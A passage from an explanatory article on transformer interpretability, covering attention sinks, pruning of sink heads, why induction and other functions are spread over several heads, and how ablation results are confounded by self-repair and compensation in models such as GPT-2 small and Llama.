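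They applied this test to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In DINOv2-G, they found both kinds of sink. One group, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs of rank about one.

Interventions confirmed that the two groups behave differently. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero had little effect on the model's final representation of the image, but replacing it with an ordinary value disrupted the representation much more. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero did substantial damage, but replacing it with a sink value from a different image did much less damage than using an ordinary value. The broadcast sinks in these heads seem to write mostly the same vector whatever the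 image shows, so they may act more like a constant offset than a summary of the image.

In another vision model, adding gates cut no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Gating can therefore change how a model shares information as well as how its heads produce almost no output. Sun and colleagues report no sign of a similar rise in first-token sinks in language models, though they didn't classify the remaining sinks by what the heads write.

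Fesser and colleagues did not run their test on language models, but Fu and colleagues found that in several language models with ordinary softmax attention, the first token's value vector was close to zero, and setting it to exactly zero hardly affected performance. This suggests that most first-token sinks in those models are no-op sinks. Fu and colleagues also note that punctuation marks, which can attract heavy attention too, often collect information from the preceding text, so heads that attend to them may be reading something useful.

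Removing the start-of-text marker can badly damage the performance of a model trained with one, even when heads use the marker only as a no-op sink. This is presumably because heads that would have attended to it must then attend to tokens with real content. It may therefore be safe to remove one of these heads but not the token it attends to.

### Pruning sink heads

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, used sinks to choose which heads to remove, scoring each head by its average attention to the start-of-text marker on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Removing any one of the highest-scoring heads barely changed the model's accuracy on that test. Removing low-scoring heads had less predictable effects and sometimes did noticeable harm. The score worked best in deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing heads with fairly high scores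 sometimes reduced accuracy.

They then removed many high-scoring heads at once. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% for Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% for Qwen3-4B. Scores fell more on tasks that require the model to write out an answer. The table gives results for GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and HumanEval (programming problems).

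| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.2% | 26.3% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5% | 66.7% | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 44.5% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.1% | 31.7% | 75.0% | 54.3% |

Qwen3-4B lost almost no accuracy on the multiple-choice tests but nearly two thirds of its accuracy on mathematics. Sok and colleagues measured attention just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, so some of the heads they removed may have been idle then but active while the model calculated. Small errors may also build up over a long answer. Measuring the same heads' attention while the model solves GSM8K problems would help distinguish between these explanations.

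The sink score was still a better guide than the alternatives tested on these two tasks. An established method that uses both weights and activations left Qwen3-4B with only 18.8% on GSM8K.

### Idle heads as unselected experts

Fu and colleagues compare idle heads to the subnetworks, or experts, that a mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE leaves unused for a given token. If the sink's value vector is zero, we can rewrite the weighted average of value vectors that a head computes at position $i$ as

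$$\sum_j A_{ij} v_j = (1 - A_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i,\text{sink}}}$$

The factor $1 - A_{i,\text{sink}}$ works like a gate on the rest of the expression, which is what the head would contribute if the sink were excluded and the remaining attention rescaled to sum to one. If a head puts 99% of its attention on the sink, the factor scales that contribution down to 1%. The comparison with experts is imperfect because a mixture-of-experts model saves computation by skipping the experts it doesn't select, whereas a transformer computes every head in full.

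Fu and colleagues averaged this gate over many tokens for each head in Llama-3.1-8B, which has ordinary softmax attention. They did the same for a GPT-OSS model using its learnable sinks and for a Qwen3-Next model using its explicit gates. In all three, some heads were mostly open and many were nearly closed. When they trained their own models with each kind of attention, those models also used their heads less evenly as training went on. The softmax can therefore explain why idle heads have similar attention patterns, but not why so many are idle, because models with another way to turn heads off also have many idle heads.

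Some of that idleness seems to waste capacity. Fu and colleagues added a training penalty for uneven use of heads. In models with 2 billion parameters, this raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.37 percentage points with ordinary attention, 0.15 with learnable sinks and 1.40 with gates.

Without the penalty, the 2-billion-parameter models mostly used the same heads on different datasets. This seems to conflict with the behavior of the Llama 2 head, which is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia-like text. Averaging may explain part of the discrepancy, because it hides rare activity. A head that is fully open on 1% of tokens and closed on the rest has the same average gate as one that is always 1% open. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B could look dormant by this measure even if it were the only head that performed its function. Researchers would need to check a head's peak activity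 on varied text, as well as its average, before calling it dormant in general.

Researchers who compare attention patterns can easily mistake this shared resting state for a shared function, just as two BERT heads can look alike because both attend mostly to the end marker. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining attention, as in the formula above, removes this false similarity. But so little attention remains that it may be noise, so the most informative comparison uses text on which at least one of the heads is open.

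Counts of first-token heads need similar care. Xu's figure of four fifths of the heads in OLMo 1B comes from sequences of random tokens, which contain little that most heads would respond to. Some of those heads might have distinct functions on ordinary text.

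## Why useful functions are spread over several heads

The softmax explains why heads with nothing to add look alike. It doesn't explain why a model has several induction heads or previous-token heads, because the model uses the output of those heads. The model may predict text exactly as well with several such heads as with one, so training doesn't favor a single head. One head might also be too narrow to perform the function alone, or several heads might learn the same function at the same time from the same text. In some newer designs, heads also share weights. Several of these causes can apply at once, and they may differ between functions.

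### Splitting a head leaves the loss unchanged

Suppose two heads in the same layer have the same attention pattern $A$. Together they write

$$h_1(x)_i + h_2(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\left(W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} + W_O^{(2)} W_V^{(2)}\right) x_j$$

at position $i$. A single head would write exactly the same thing if its OV circuit were the sum of the two. So if one head with the OV circuit $M$ does a job well, two heads with $M/2$ each do it equally well, and so do two heads with $0.9M$ and $0.1M$. One head could even have $M+N$ and the other $-N$, with $N$ cancelling out. The predictions are the same in every case, and so is the training loss. Which split a model ends up with would depend on its starting weights and the path that training took.

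Weight decay does distinguish between the splits. The argument for this is a derivation, not an experimental finding, and it treats weight decay as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which only approximates what AdamW does. Multiplying both $W_O$ and $W_V$ by $1/\sqrt{2}$ halves the OV circuit, and two such heads have the same total penalty as the original:

$$2\left(\left\lVert \tfrac{W_O}{\sqrt{2}}\right\rVert_F^2 + \left\lVert \tfrac{W_V}{\sqrt{2}}\right\rVert_F^2\right) = \lVert W_O\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_V\rVert_F^2$$

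Two heads can't divide the QK circuit in this way, because halving the attention scores would flatten the attention pattern. Each head therefore needs full-size query and key weights. If the squared entries of each of the single head's four matrices add up to 1, the penalty is 4 for one head, 6 for two heads, and $2+2n$ for $n$ heads.

Weight decay should therefore reduce the number of copies, although it may be too weak, or training too short, to remove them all. The weakest copies should fade first, because a less precise attention pattern matters little in a head that writes little. Bali and colleagues found that weight decay makes heads more repeatable between runs, which fits this account, although repeatability doesn't show how many copies a model has.

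The derivation applies only to heads with the same attention pattern. Induction heads that attend to different places in ordinary text are not pieces of one larger head. Some of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied differ in this way.

### A head can write in only so many directions

Everything a head moves passes through its value vector, so its OV circuit has a rank of at most $d_{\text{head}}$. In GPT-2 small, $d_{\text{head}}$ is 64 and the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so copying a whole residual-stream vector to another position would take 12 heads with the same attention pattern. More generally, if the best possible transfer has rank $R$, it takes at least $R/d_{\text{head}}$ heads. Unlike free splitting, this limit favors using several heads, because the model would predict worse with only one.

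It is unclear how many functions need more dimensions than one head has. Copying a token's identity may not, because 64 dimensions can hold thousands of nearly perpendicular directions. Limited width better explains heads that share an attention pattern but each carry different information about a word in its context.

### Too many matches for one head

Heads are also narrow on the QK side, which limits how many pairs of tokens they can match reliably. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, models an attention layer that has to store a list of links, each of which says that one item should attend to another. Given any selection of the items, the layer must find all the links among them. The layer's budget is the total length of its key vectors, $D_K = h\,d_k$, for $h$ heads with keys of length $d_k$. Adler proves that storing $m'$ links between $m$ items requires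 a budget that grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream.

Many small heads can store more links than one large head with the same total key length, even when each item links to only one other and so never needs to attend to two places at once. If there are far more items than dimensions, the items' vectors overlap, and each link a head stores adds some noise to its scores for the other links. Spreading the links over more heads leaves fewer in each head to interfere with one another.

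This works only if the noise in one head doesn't add to the scores in another. In Adler's main model, a link counts as present if any head's score for it passes a threshold. If the model added the heads' scores instead, the small heads would be equivalent to one large head. Adler finds a similar advantage for multiple heads with softmax attention, where each head normalises its own scores. In experiments with the threshold model, the best number of heads rose in proportion to $m/d_{\text{model}}$, as the theory predicts. Multiple heads also helped in a full one-layer transformer that used GPT-2's embeddings and learned a retrieval task similar to induction.

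Adler connects this to the redundancy that pruning studies report, and suggests that repeating an important link in several heads could reduce noise. But the main argument is that links are divided between heads, which would make the heads specialists. If one head matched repeated names and another matched repeated numbers, both might pass a test for induction, but neither could replace the other. Scoring each head separately on different kinds of token would reveal this division, which an average over random tokens would hide.

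It is also unclear how much of the theory applies to induction. The lower bound reflects how many different lists of links the weights must be able to store. Induction uses one very regular list, in which every token matches itself, and a head may need much less capacity to store it than to store an arbitrary list of the same length.

### Spare heads speed up learning

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed evidence on how several induction heads form. They trained two-layer transformers with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each training example showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random between examples, so the model could succeed only by finding the matching character and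 copying the label that followed it.

Accuracy first stalled at about 50%, when the model had learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen. It then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. All eight heads in that layer attended more to the correct label than to the wrong one. Head 3 did so most strongly and formed first.

Singh and colleagues then ablated the eight second-layer heads in two ways. Removing any one head except Head 3 had almost no effect. Removing only Head 3 still left accuracy at about 98%, so the seven weaker heads could together replace the strongest one. When they instead kept one head and removed the other seven, Head 3 reached 98% accuracy and Head 2 reached 75%, and heads with stronger induction patterns generally did better. Removing heads one at a time would therefore have wrongly suggested that seven of the eight were useless.

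They describe the heads as additive because the loss fell each time they switched on another head, starting from the strongest. For accuracy, however, either Head 3 alone or the other seven together seems to be enough. Both descriptions can be true if each head slightly raises the correct label's logit. These increases add up, but accuracy stops rising once the correct label has the highest logit. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether heads appear to share a job or back each other up.

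To test whether the task needs several heads, the researchers retrained the model with only one second-layer head active from the start, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, but the abrupt improvement came later than with all eight heads active. When Head 3 and any one other head were active, the loss fell almost as quickly as with all eight. In this model, the extra heads made learning faster but were not needed to reach near-perfect training accuracy.

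Limited width can't explain the copies in this model. A head had only five labels to copy, which takes at most five dimensions, and heads in a model of this size would normally have width eight. Training also used no dropout, so the model didn't have to work with heads missing, and the optimiser described, plain Adam, has no weight decay. Copies that arise because splitting a function carries no penalty should be most common under these conditions, though a model this small on an artificial task can't show how common they are in language models.

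Another possibility is that later heads correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Singh and colleagues call this the "residual heads" hypothesis and found mixed evidence for it. Acting alone, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of 78,400 examples, and the other heads tended to do worse on those examples than on the rest, perhaps because the examples were hard. To test copying separately, the researchers gave each head a perfect attention pattern. Head 3 then made few mistakes, concentrated on two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 copied those two almost perfectly. The heads may therefore make up for each other's copying errors, but not for errors in where they attend.

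### Shared inputs from earlier heads

The induction heads in these models also share their inputs. The first layer had three previous-token heads. To trace the connections, Singh and colleagues removed all but one head in each layer, while holding the second layer's value vectors at their usual values. Six of the pairs that included a previous-token head beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between the two labels. One previous-token head worked with three different induction heads, and the strongest induction head worked with all three previous-token heads. The best pair reached about 90%.

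Pairing each induction head with its own previous-token head would therefore misrepresent the model. Several induction heads read the same information, which may explain why they tend to form together. The first previous-token head to form writes its output into the residual stream, where every head in a later layer can read it, so induction becomes easier for all of those heads to learn at once.

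One experiment gives this some support. When the researchers supplied a finished previous-token step from the start and let a single second-layer head learn the rest, the abrupt improvement took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. Their method also kept the two kinds of information separate in the residual stream, which made the task a little easier. They didn't test whether more heads learn induction when the step is available early.

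### The same text trains several heads

Several heads could also develop the same function because they learn from the same signal in the training text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such a signal in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training sample, they estimated how much giving it slightly more weight in training would strengthen a chosen head's induction behaviour, using only the gradients of that head's own parameters. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as computer code, LaTeX and XML.

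They then retrained the models with some training samples removed or repeated. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen for their influence, delayed the target head's formation, and repeating influential samples sped it up. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect.

In the 14-million-parameter model, the training samples that most influenced one induction head overlapped heavily with those for the other induction heads. The 100,000 most influential samples for one head had estimated effects about ten times as large on other induction heads as on most of the remaining heads. When Chen and colleagues repeated or removed the samples they had chosen for one induction head, the scores of the others changed too. The same training text therefore pushes several heads towards induction at once. But the researchers chose heads already known to become induction heads,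 so the result doesn't explain why those heads responded to the text and others did not.

Changing the training data affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. When the researchers removed or repeated influential samples, the induction scores still eventually reached similar levels. The target head's score kept rising even when they ignored 95% of the samples during the period in which the head normally forms. Ordinary text seems to contain so much repetition that removing a small part of it can't prevent induction. None of these experiments removed all repetition, so they don't show that a transformer would learn induction from any text.

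From a preliminary comparison, Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can redistribute a function among a bigger pool of redundant heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has 24 heads, the changes to the data moved most heads' induction scores in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, which has 144 heads, some induction heads became weaker and others stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26.

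Free splitting would allow this, since one head's share can shrink without harm if the other heads' shares grow to match. But the induction score measures attention, so it doesn't show whether the heads' summed output stayed the same. A slightly different training run might also rearrange heads by chance. Comparing several runs whose data differed only at random would show how much heads rearrange without a targeted change.

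### Heads come to share keys more than values

Evidence from larger models is less direct because few researchers can retrain them. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well one head's vectors predict another's. The researchers ran 150 text samples through Llama-3.1 8B and other models and recorded every head's key, query and value vectors at each token, about 30,000 tokens in all. For each pair of heads, they fitted the linear map that best predicts one head's vectors from the other's and calculated its $R^2$, the share of the variance it explains.

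For keys in the trained Llama model, the median $R^2$ over pairs was between 0.50 and 0.57. With random weights, the same model had a mean below 0.05. Using the best five heads as predictors raised the mean in the trained model to 0.76.

Some predictability would arise by chance. If two heads have random weights and the residual stream varies equally in all directions, one head's keys should explain about $d_{\text{head}}/d_{\text{model}}$ of the variance in the other's. For Llama-3.1 8B, this is 128/4,096, or 3%, which agrees with the measurement before training. Five heads would explain about 16% by chance, so 0.76 is still high. But part of the improvement over a single predictor comes from having more dimensions.

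To find out when the similarity arises, the researchers followed OLMo-2 7B through its training. They measured how many dimensions the heads in a layer have in common:

$$\text{overlap dimension} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{rank}(W_K^{(h)}) - \text{rank}\big([W_K^{(1)}, \ldots, W_K^{(H)}]\big)$$

If two heads each read 128 dimensions and share exactly ten, their combined rank is 246, so their overlap dimension is 10. Early in training, the heads of a layer shared fewer than five dimensions. The overlap then grew steadily, fastest for keys and more slowly for queries, while the value weights stayed nearly perpendicular. At first, the best predictor of a head's vectors was usually a head in another layer, but after 50,000 to 100,000 steps it was more often one in the same layer.

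Replacing values with predictions also hurt the model's performance more than replacing keys. When the researchers replaced half of the heads' keys in Llama-3.1 8B with predictions from other heads, its average score on a set of mathematics tests fell from 36.8% to 34.8%. Replacing half of the values lowered it to 32.5%. This comparison may exaggerate the difference between keys and values, because attention can tolerate some errors in keys. For example, if a prediction shifts all keys by the same vector, every score for a given query changes by the same amount and the softmax gives the same attention pattern.

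High predictability doesn't by itself show that heads have learned similar weights. If the trained residual stream varies mostly along a few directions, two heads with unrelated weights could have predictable keys, because the keys of both would mainly reflect those directions. Applying random key weights to the trained model's residual stream would show how much of the $R^2$ comes from the stream alone. The overlap dimension avoids this problem because it depends only on the weights. Keys and values in a layer are computed from the same stream, so the difference in their overlaps must come from what the heads learned.

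These results suggest that heads in a layer often use the same features to decide where to attend but move different information from those positions. The limited-width account predicts this. Free splitting also permits it, because two heads can divide an OV circuit by direction, each writing different directions. But if each head had a half-strength copy of the same OV circuit, their value weights would overlap, so that arrangement is probably not the usual one.

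*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* concludes that the similarity is learned and not architectural. The comparison with random weights shows that the similarity has to be learned, but the architecture may still make it easy to learn. The researchers leave open which architectural factors and training dynamics cause it.

### Designs that share keys and values

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value weights but each head keeps its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values. This is the strongest architectural bias toward duplication, but it duplicates weights and not necessarily functions, because the heads' queries can still differ.

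Sharing $W_V$ also removes one reason to split a function between heads in the same group. If two of these heads have the same attention pattern, their combined OV circuit is $(W_O^{(1)}+W_O^{(2)})\,W_V$, which still has a rank of at most $d_{\text{head}}$. The second head doesn't raise this limit, so a model that needs to transfer information through more dimensions must use a head from another group.

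Under weight decay, however, copies within a group add little penalty. The two heads share $W_K$ and $W_V$, so these matrices are penalized only once, and two output matrices of half magnitude have half the total penalty of one at full magnitude. The same kind of derivation as before gives a total penalty of $2\sqrt{n} + 2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ heads, once training has balanced the shared matrices against the separate ones.

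| Heads with the same function | Penalty, separate keys and values | Penalty, shared keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |

If weight decay limits the number of copies in practice, grouped-query models should have more copies within groups than ordinary models have among the same number of heads. No difference would suggest that weight decay is too weak to limit the number of copies.

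Adler cites grouped-query attention as indirect support for the capacity argument. Models run faster but perform worse when all heads share the same keys and values, and dividing the heads into several groups, each with its own keys and values, recovers the quality. This fits the idea that key capacity is limited, but it doesn't show whether sharing keys or sharing values causes the loss, because these designs share both.

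Latent attention goes further. All the heads in a layer derive their values and most of their keys from one short vector $c$, which the model computes from the residual stream at each position:

$$c = \text{norm}(W_D\,x), \qquad v_h = W_{UV}^{(h)}\,c, \qquad k_h = \big[\,W_{UK}^{(h)}\,c\,;\; k_h^{\text{position}}\,\big]$$

The last part of the key comes directly from the residual stream and encodes the token's position. *Through the Bottleneck* examines a model in which $c$ has 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 512.

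That model's five induction heads are all in layer 12 and are each 64 dimensions wide, so the 128-dimensional compressed vector has room for only two heads' worth of values. If all five had the same attention pattern, two of them could write everything that the five write together. Limited width could then explain a second induction head in that layer, but not the other three. The compression also doesn't seem to use its full width, since on average 59 of the 128 dimensions accounted for 99% of the compression matrix's total squared size.

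The heads' location is weak evidence that the shared vector brings induction heads together. Their induction scores were only 0.19 to 0.25, while the best previous-token heads scored about 0.95 or more on a separate test of previous-token behavior. The researchers measured induction on simple children's stories, where many repeated words have a simpler explanation than induction, rather than on random tokens. They also compared the heads' location with that in Olsson and colleagues' models, which differ in many other ways. Training an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same text, with several seeds for each design, would show whether the shared vector has this effect.

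### Telling the causes apart

None of these results shows that a transformer must spread induction over several heads. Singh and colleagues' models learned their task with one induction head, so in that case the architecture at most makes several heads easy to learn. Free splitting supports only the weakest claim, that the architecture permits copies. Limited width and interference would give the architecture a larger role, because they would make several heads better than one. However, there is only indirect evidence that they produce the induction heads in real language models.

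The causes predict different things, which makes them possible to separate.

| Possible cause | What should reduce the number of heads | How the heads should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Free splitting | Stronger weight decay | In how much each contributes, with shares that vary between runs |
| Limited output width | Wider heads | In the directions they write |
| Interference between matches | A wider residual stream | In the tokens they match |
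| Learning at the same time | A finished head from the start of training | In strength, with the fastest learner strongest |

A useful experiment would be to train small language models on the same text, changing one of these settings at a time and repeating each version with several seeds. Researchers would need to count induction heads by one fixed rule and also check each head's output, since wider heads might make the outputs more alike without changing the count.

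Singh and colleagues' method already suits the last row. In one experiment, they fixed the attention pattern of a single second-layer head at various degrees of induction and left the other heads free to learn. They reported the effect on the loss, but not how many of the other heads became induction heads. If the others still learned induction when one head performed it perfectly from the start, simultaneous learning couldn't be the whole explanation. If they didn't, many of the copies in ordinary models may be left over from a period when several heads were learning the same function and none had finished.

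## What ablation shows when other components compensate

Removing the strongest induction head in Singh and colleagues' small model was a poor way to measure its normal contribution, because the other induction heads could replace it. Measurement is harder still in language models, because the remaining components often change their output after a removal, an effect researchers call self-repair. Some self-repair comes from heads that take over the removed head's function, but much of it comes from components that had been counteracting that head and now do so less.

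### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the Mary-and-John task, which they call indirect object identification. A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues traced this procedure through GPT-2 small with path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, held the other heads fixed, and let the change reach only the component they were studying. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on back to the early layers. The table lists the classes of heads they found in the order information flows, with layers numbered from 0.

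| Class | Heads | Layers | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | Write "John" into the stream at the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | Attend from the end to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
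| Name Mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Attend from the end to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Attend from the end to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 9 to 11 | Contribute more when the Name Movers are missing |

The 26 heads include one duplicate-token head and two induction heads that Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy" because they also attend to other words.

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals, which name is repeated and where it first occurred. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" was roughly

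$$2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 if the signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. Reversing only the position signal made the model prefer "John", whereas reversing only the name signal did not. The circuit also suggests a way to confuse the model, which is to repeat "Mary" as well. On such sentences the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original ones.

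### The circuit still works without its Name Movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, which lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the model without these heads and found that several heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They labelled eight of these Backup Name Movers, using a somewhat arbitrary cutoff of a 2% effect.

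One of the two Negative Name Movers now lowered the logit of "Mary" by less than before, and the other, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), raised it slightly. Part of the compensation therefore came from heads that had been counteracting the Name Movers.

Backup heads make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit that left out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit looks better by this test. But when they removed the same heads from both the smaller circuit and the model, the model did much better than the circuit because it still had components that could compensate.

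The 26-head circuit passed this harder test when random sets of heads or whole classes of heads were removed, but it failed on sets found by searching for the worst ones to remove. For some of those sets, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Even this unusually detailed circuit therefore leaves out components that matter after some removals.

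### Compensation between layers

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 tolerated losing its Name Movers because it was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may have strengthened it in GPT-2.

The experiment used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, it replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on other prompts. It then compared every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

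In examples from McGrath et al. (2023), removing one attention layer made the attention in layer 20 contribute more, which they call the Hydra effect. Several late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the top answer, and after the removal they lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. After removals in earlier layers, later attention provided much of the compensation, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from MLPs.

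McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why an ablation alone can't separate these two changes. Suppose a component writes $u$ towards the answer. If a later component writes the negative of the first one's output, the total is zero whether or not the first is present. If the later component instead writes nothing when the first is present and $u$ when it is missing, the total is $u$ in both cases. Removing the first component doesn't change the total in either arrangement, but the model contains a substitute only in the second.

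The experiments removed whole layers, so they don't show whether any single head in layer 20 did the same job as a head in the missing layer. They also don't explain why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. One conjecture is that training updates occasionally break components, which would favour models that can work without them.

### A head that suppresses predicted words

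*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does on ordinary web text. When earlier components predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", apparently because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

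The head's weights fit this description. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96%, a query representing the prediction of a token matches that token better than any other. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head writes except this suppression, and 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained. Few heads have such a complete description. It replaces the label "Negative Name Mover", which came from one narrow task and describes copy suppression when the predicted word is a name.

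Head 10.7 compensates because it responds to how strongly the model predicts "Mary". When researchers remove the Name Movers, that prediction weakens, so the head attends to "Mary" less and lowers that name's logit less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct effect rose after the removal. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They raise the logits of names they attend to. The Name Movers' output normally reduces their attention to names, so they attend to names more when it is removed. To test whether these heads also respond to the prediction of "Mary" itself, McDougall and colleagues excluded the "Mary" direction from the change they passed on to later heads. Most backup heads responded almost as before, so some other part of the Name Movers' output must control them. Researchers don't know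 what that part contains.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 suppresses a word, it leaves less for head 11.10 in the next layer to suppress, so 11.10 suppresses more if 10.7 is removed. This link accounted for up to half of the effect that 10.7 has on the model's loss through later components. The two heads do seem to duplicate each other's function, and an experimenter who removed only 10.7 would underestimate how much it normally suppresses.

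### Self-repair on ordinary text

These findings came from narrow tasks or from removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text in several model families, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect:

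$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changed, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, including heads with no attention or MLP layer after them. In those cases the cause has to be the rescaling, or normalisation, that the model applies before it computes the logits. The model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$. If nothing else changes,

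$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the logit by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce nearly all the self-repair in the earlier example, without any other component changing.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values. In places they also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the total self-repair is 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

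Another part of the compensation comes from MLP neurons that oppose the head. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the opposition, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. On any one token, a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama 7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, on over 40% of the tokens tested the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But which neurons mattered varied with the text. For a head in Pythia 160M, no single neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for neurons, because small changes to the experiment could change it a lot, and because many other neurons changed slightly in ways that mostly cancelled out.

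In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair after removing an attention head is imperfect and noisy. On average, it restores only part of what the head contributed, and the amount varies widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the correct token's logit ends up higher than before the removal. They doubt that one mechanism or simple rule could explain all of this behavior.

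They speculate that backup heads exist because each layer may refine the draft answer in the residual stream where it can. Several heads could then be able to move names, with the earliest one doing so and leaving a signal that the name has been moved. In support of this, they observed the Backup Name Movers moving names on more general text, and also when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. On this account, the "backup" heads are ordinary name-moving heads that come later, which makes them better candidates for real duplicates than their label suggests.

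Rushing and Nanda have the impression that other components do not compensate in this way for the loss of previous-token and induction heads. They present this as anecdotal, but it is consistent with Xu's finding that induction dropped sharply when those heads were removed.

### Compensation without a switch

Deleting a component gives two measurements, one with the component's signal and one without. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that two measurements are too few to tell whether another component switches on after damage or was responding to the signal all along. They propose changing the signal in steps instead.

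They describe a component's contribution to the model's answer as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of the upstream signal that remains. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint between the signals for two opposite answers, and −1 when the signal is fully reversed. The slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the component responds to that signal, and "own" is what it contributes at the midpoint. The table compares a component with own = 1 and $\gamma=-3$ to a hypothetical one that switches on when the signal is gone.

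| Signal remaining ($\lambda$) | Fixed response ($1-3\lambda$) | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0 (midpoint) | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
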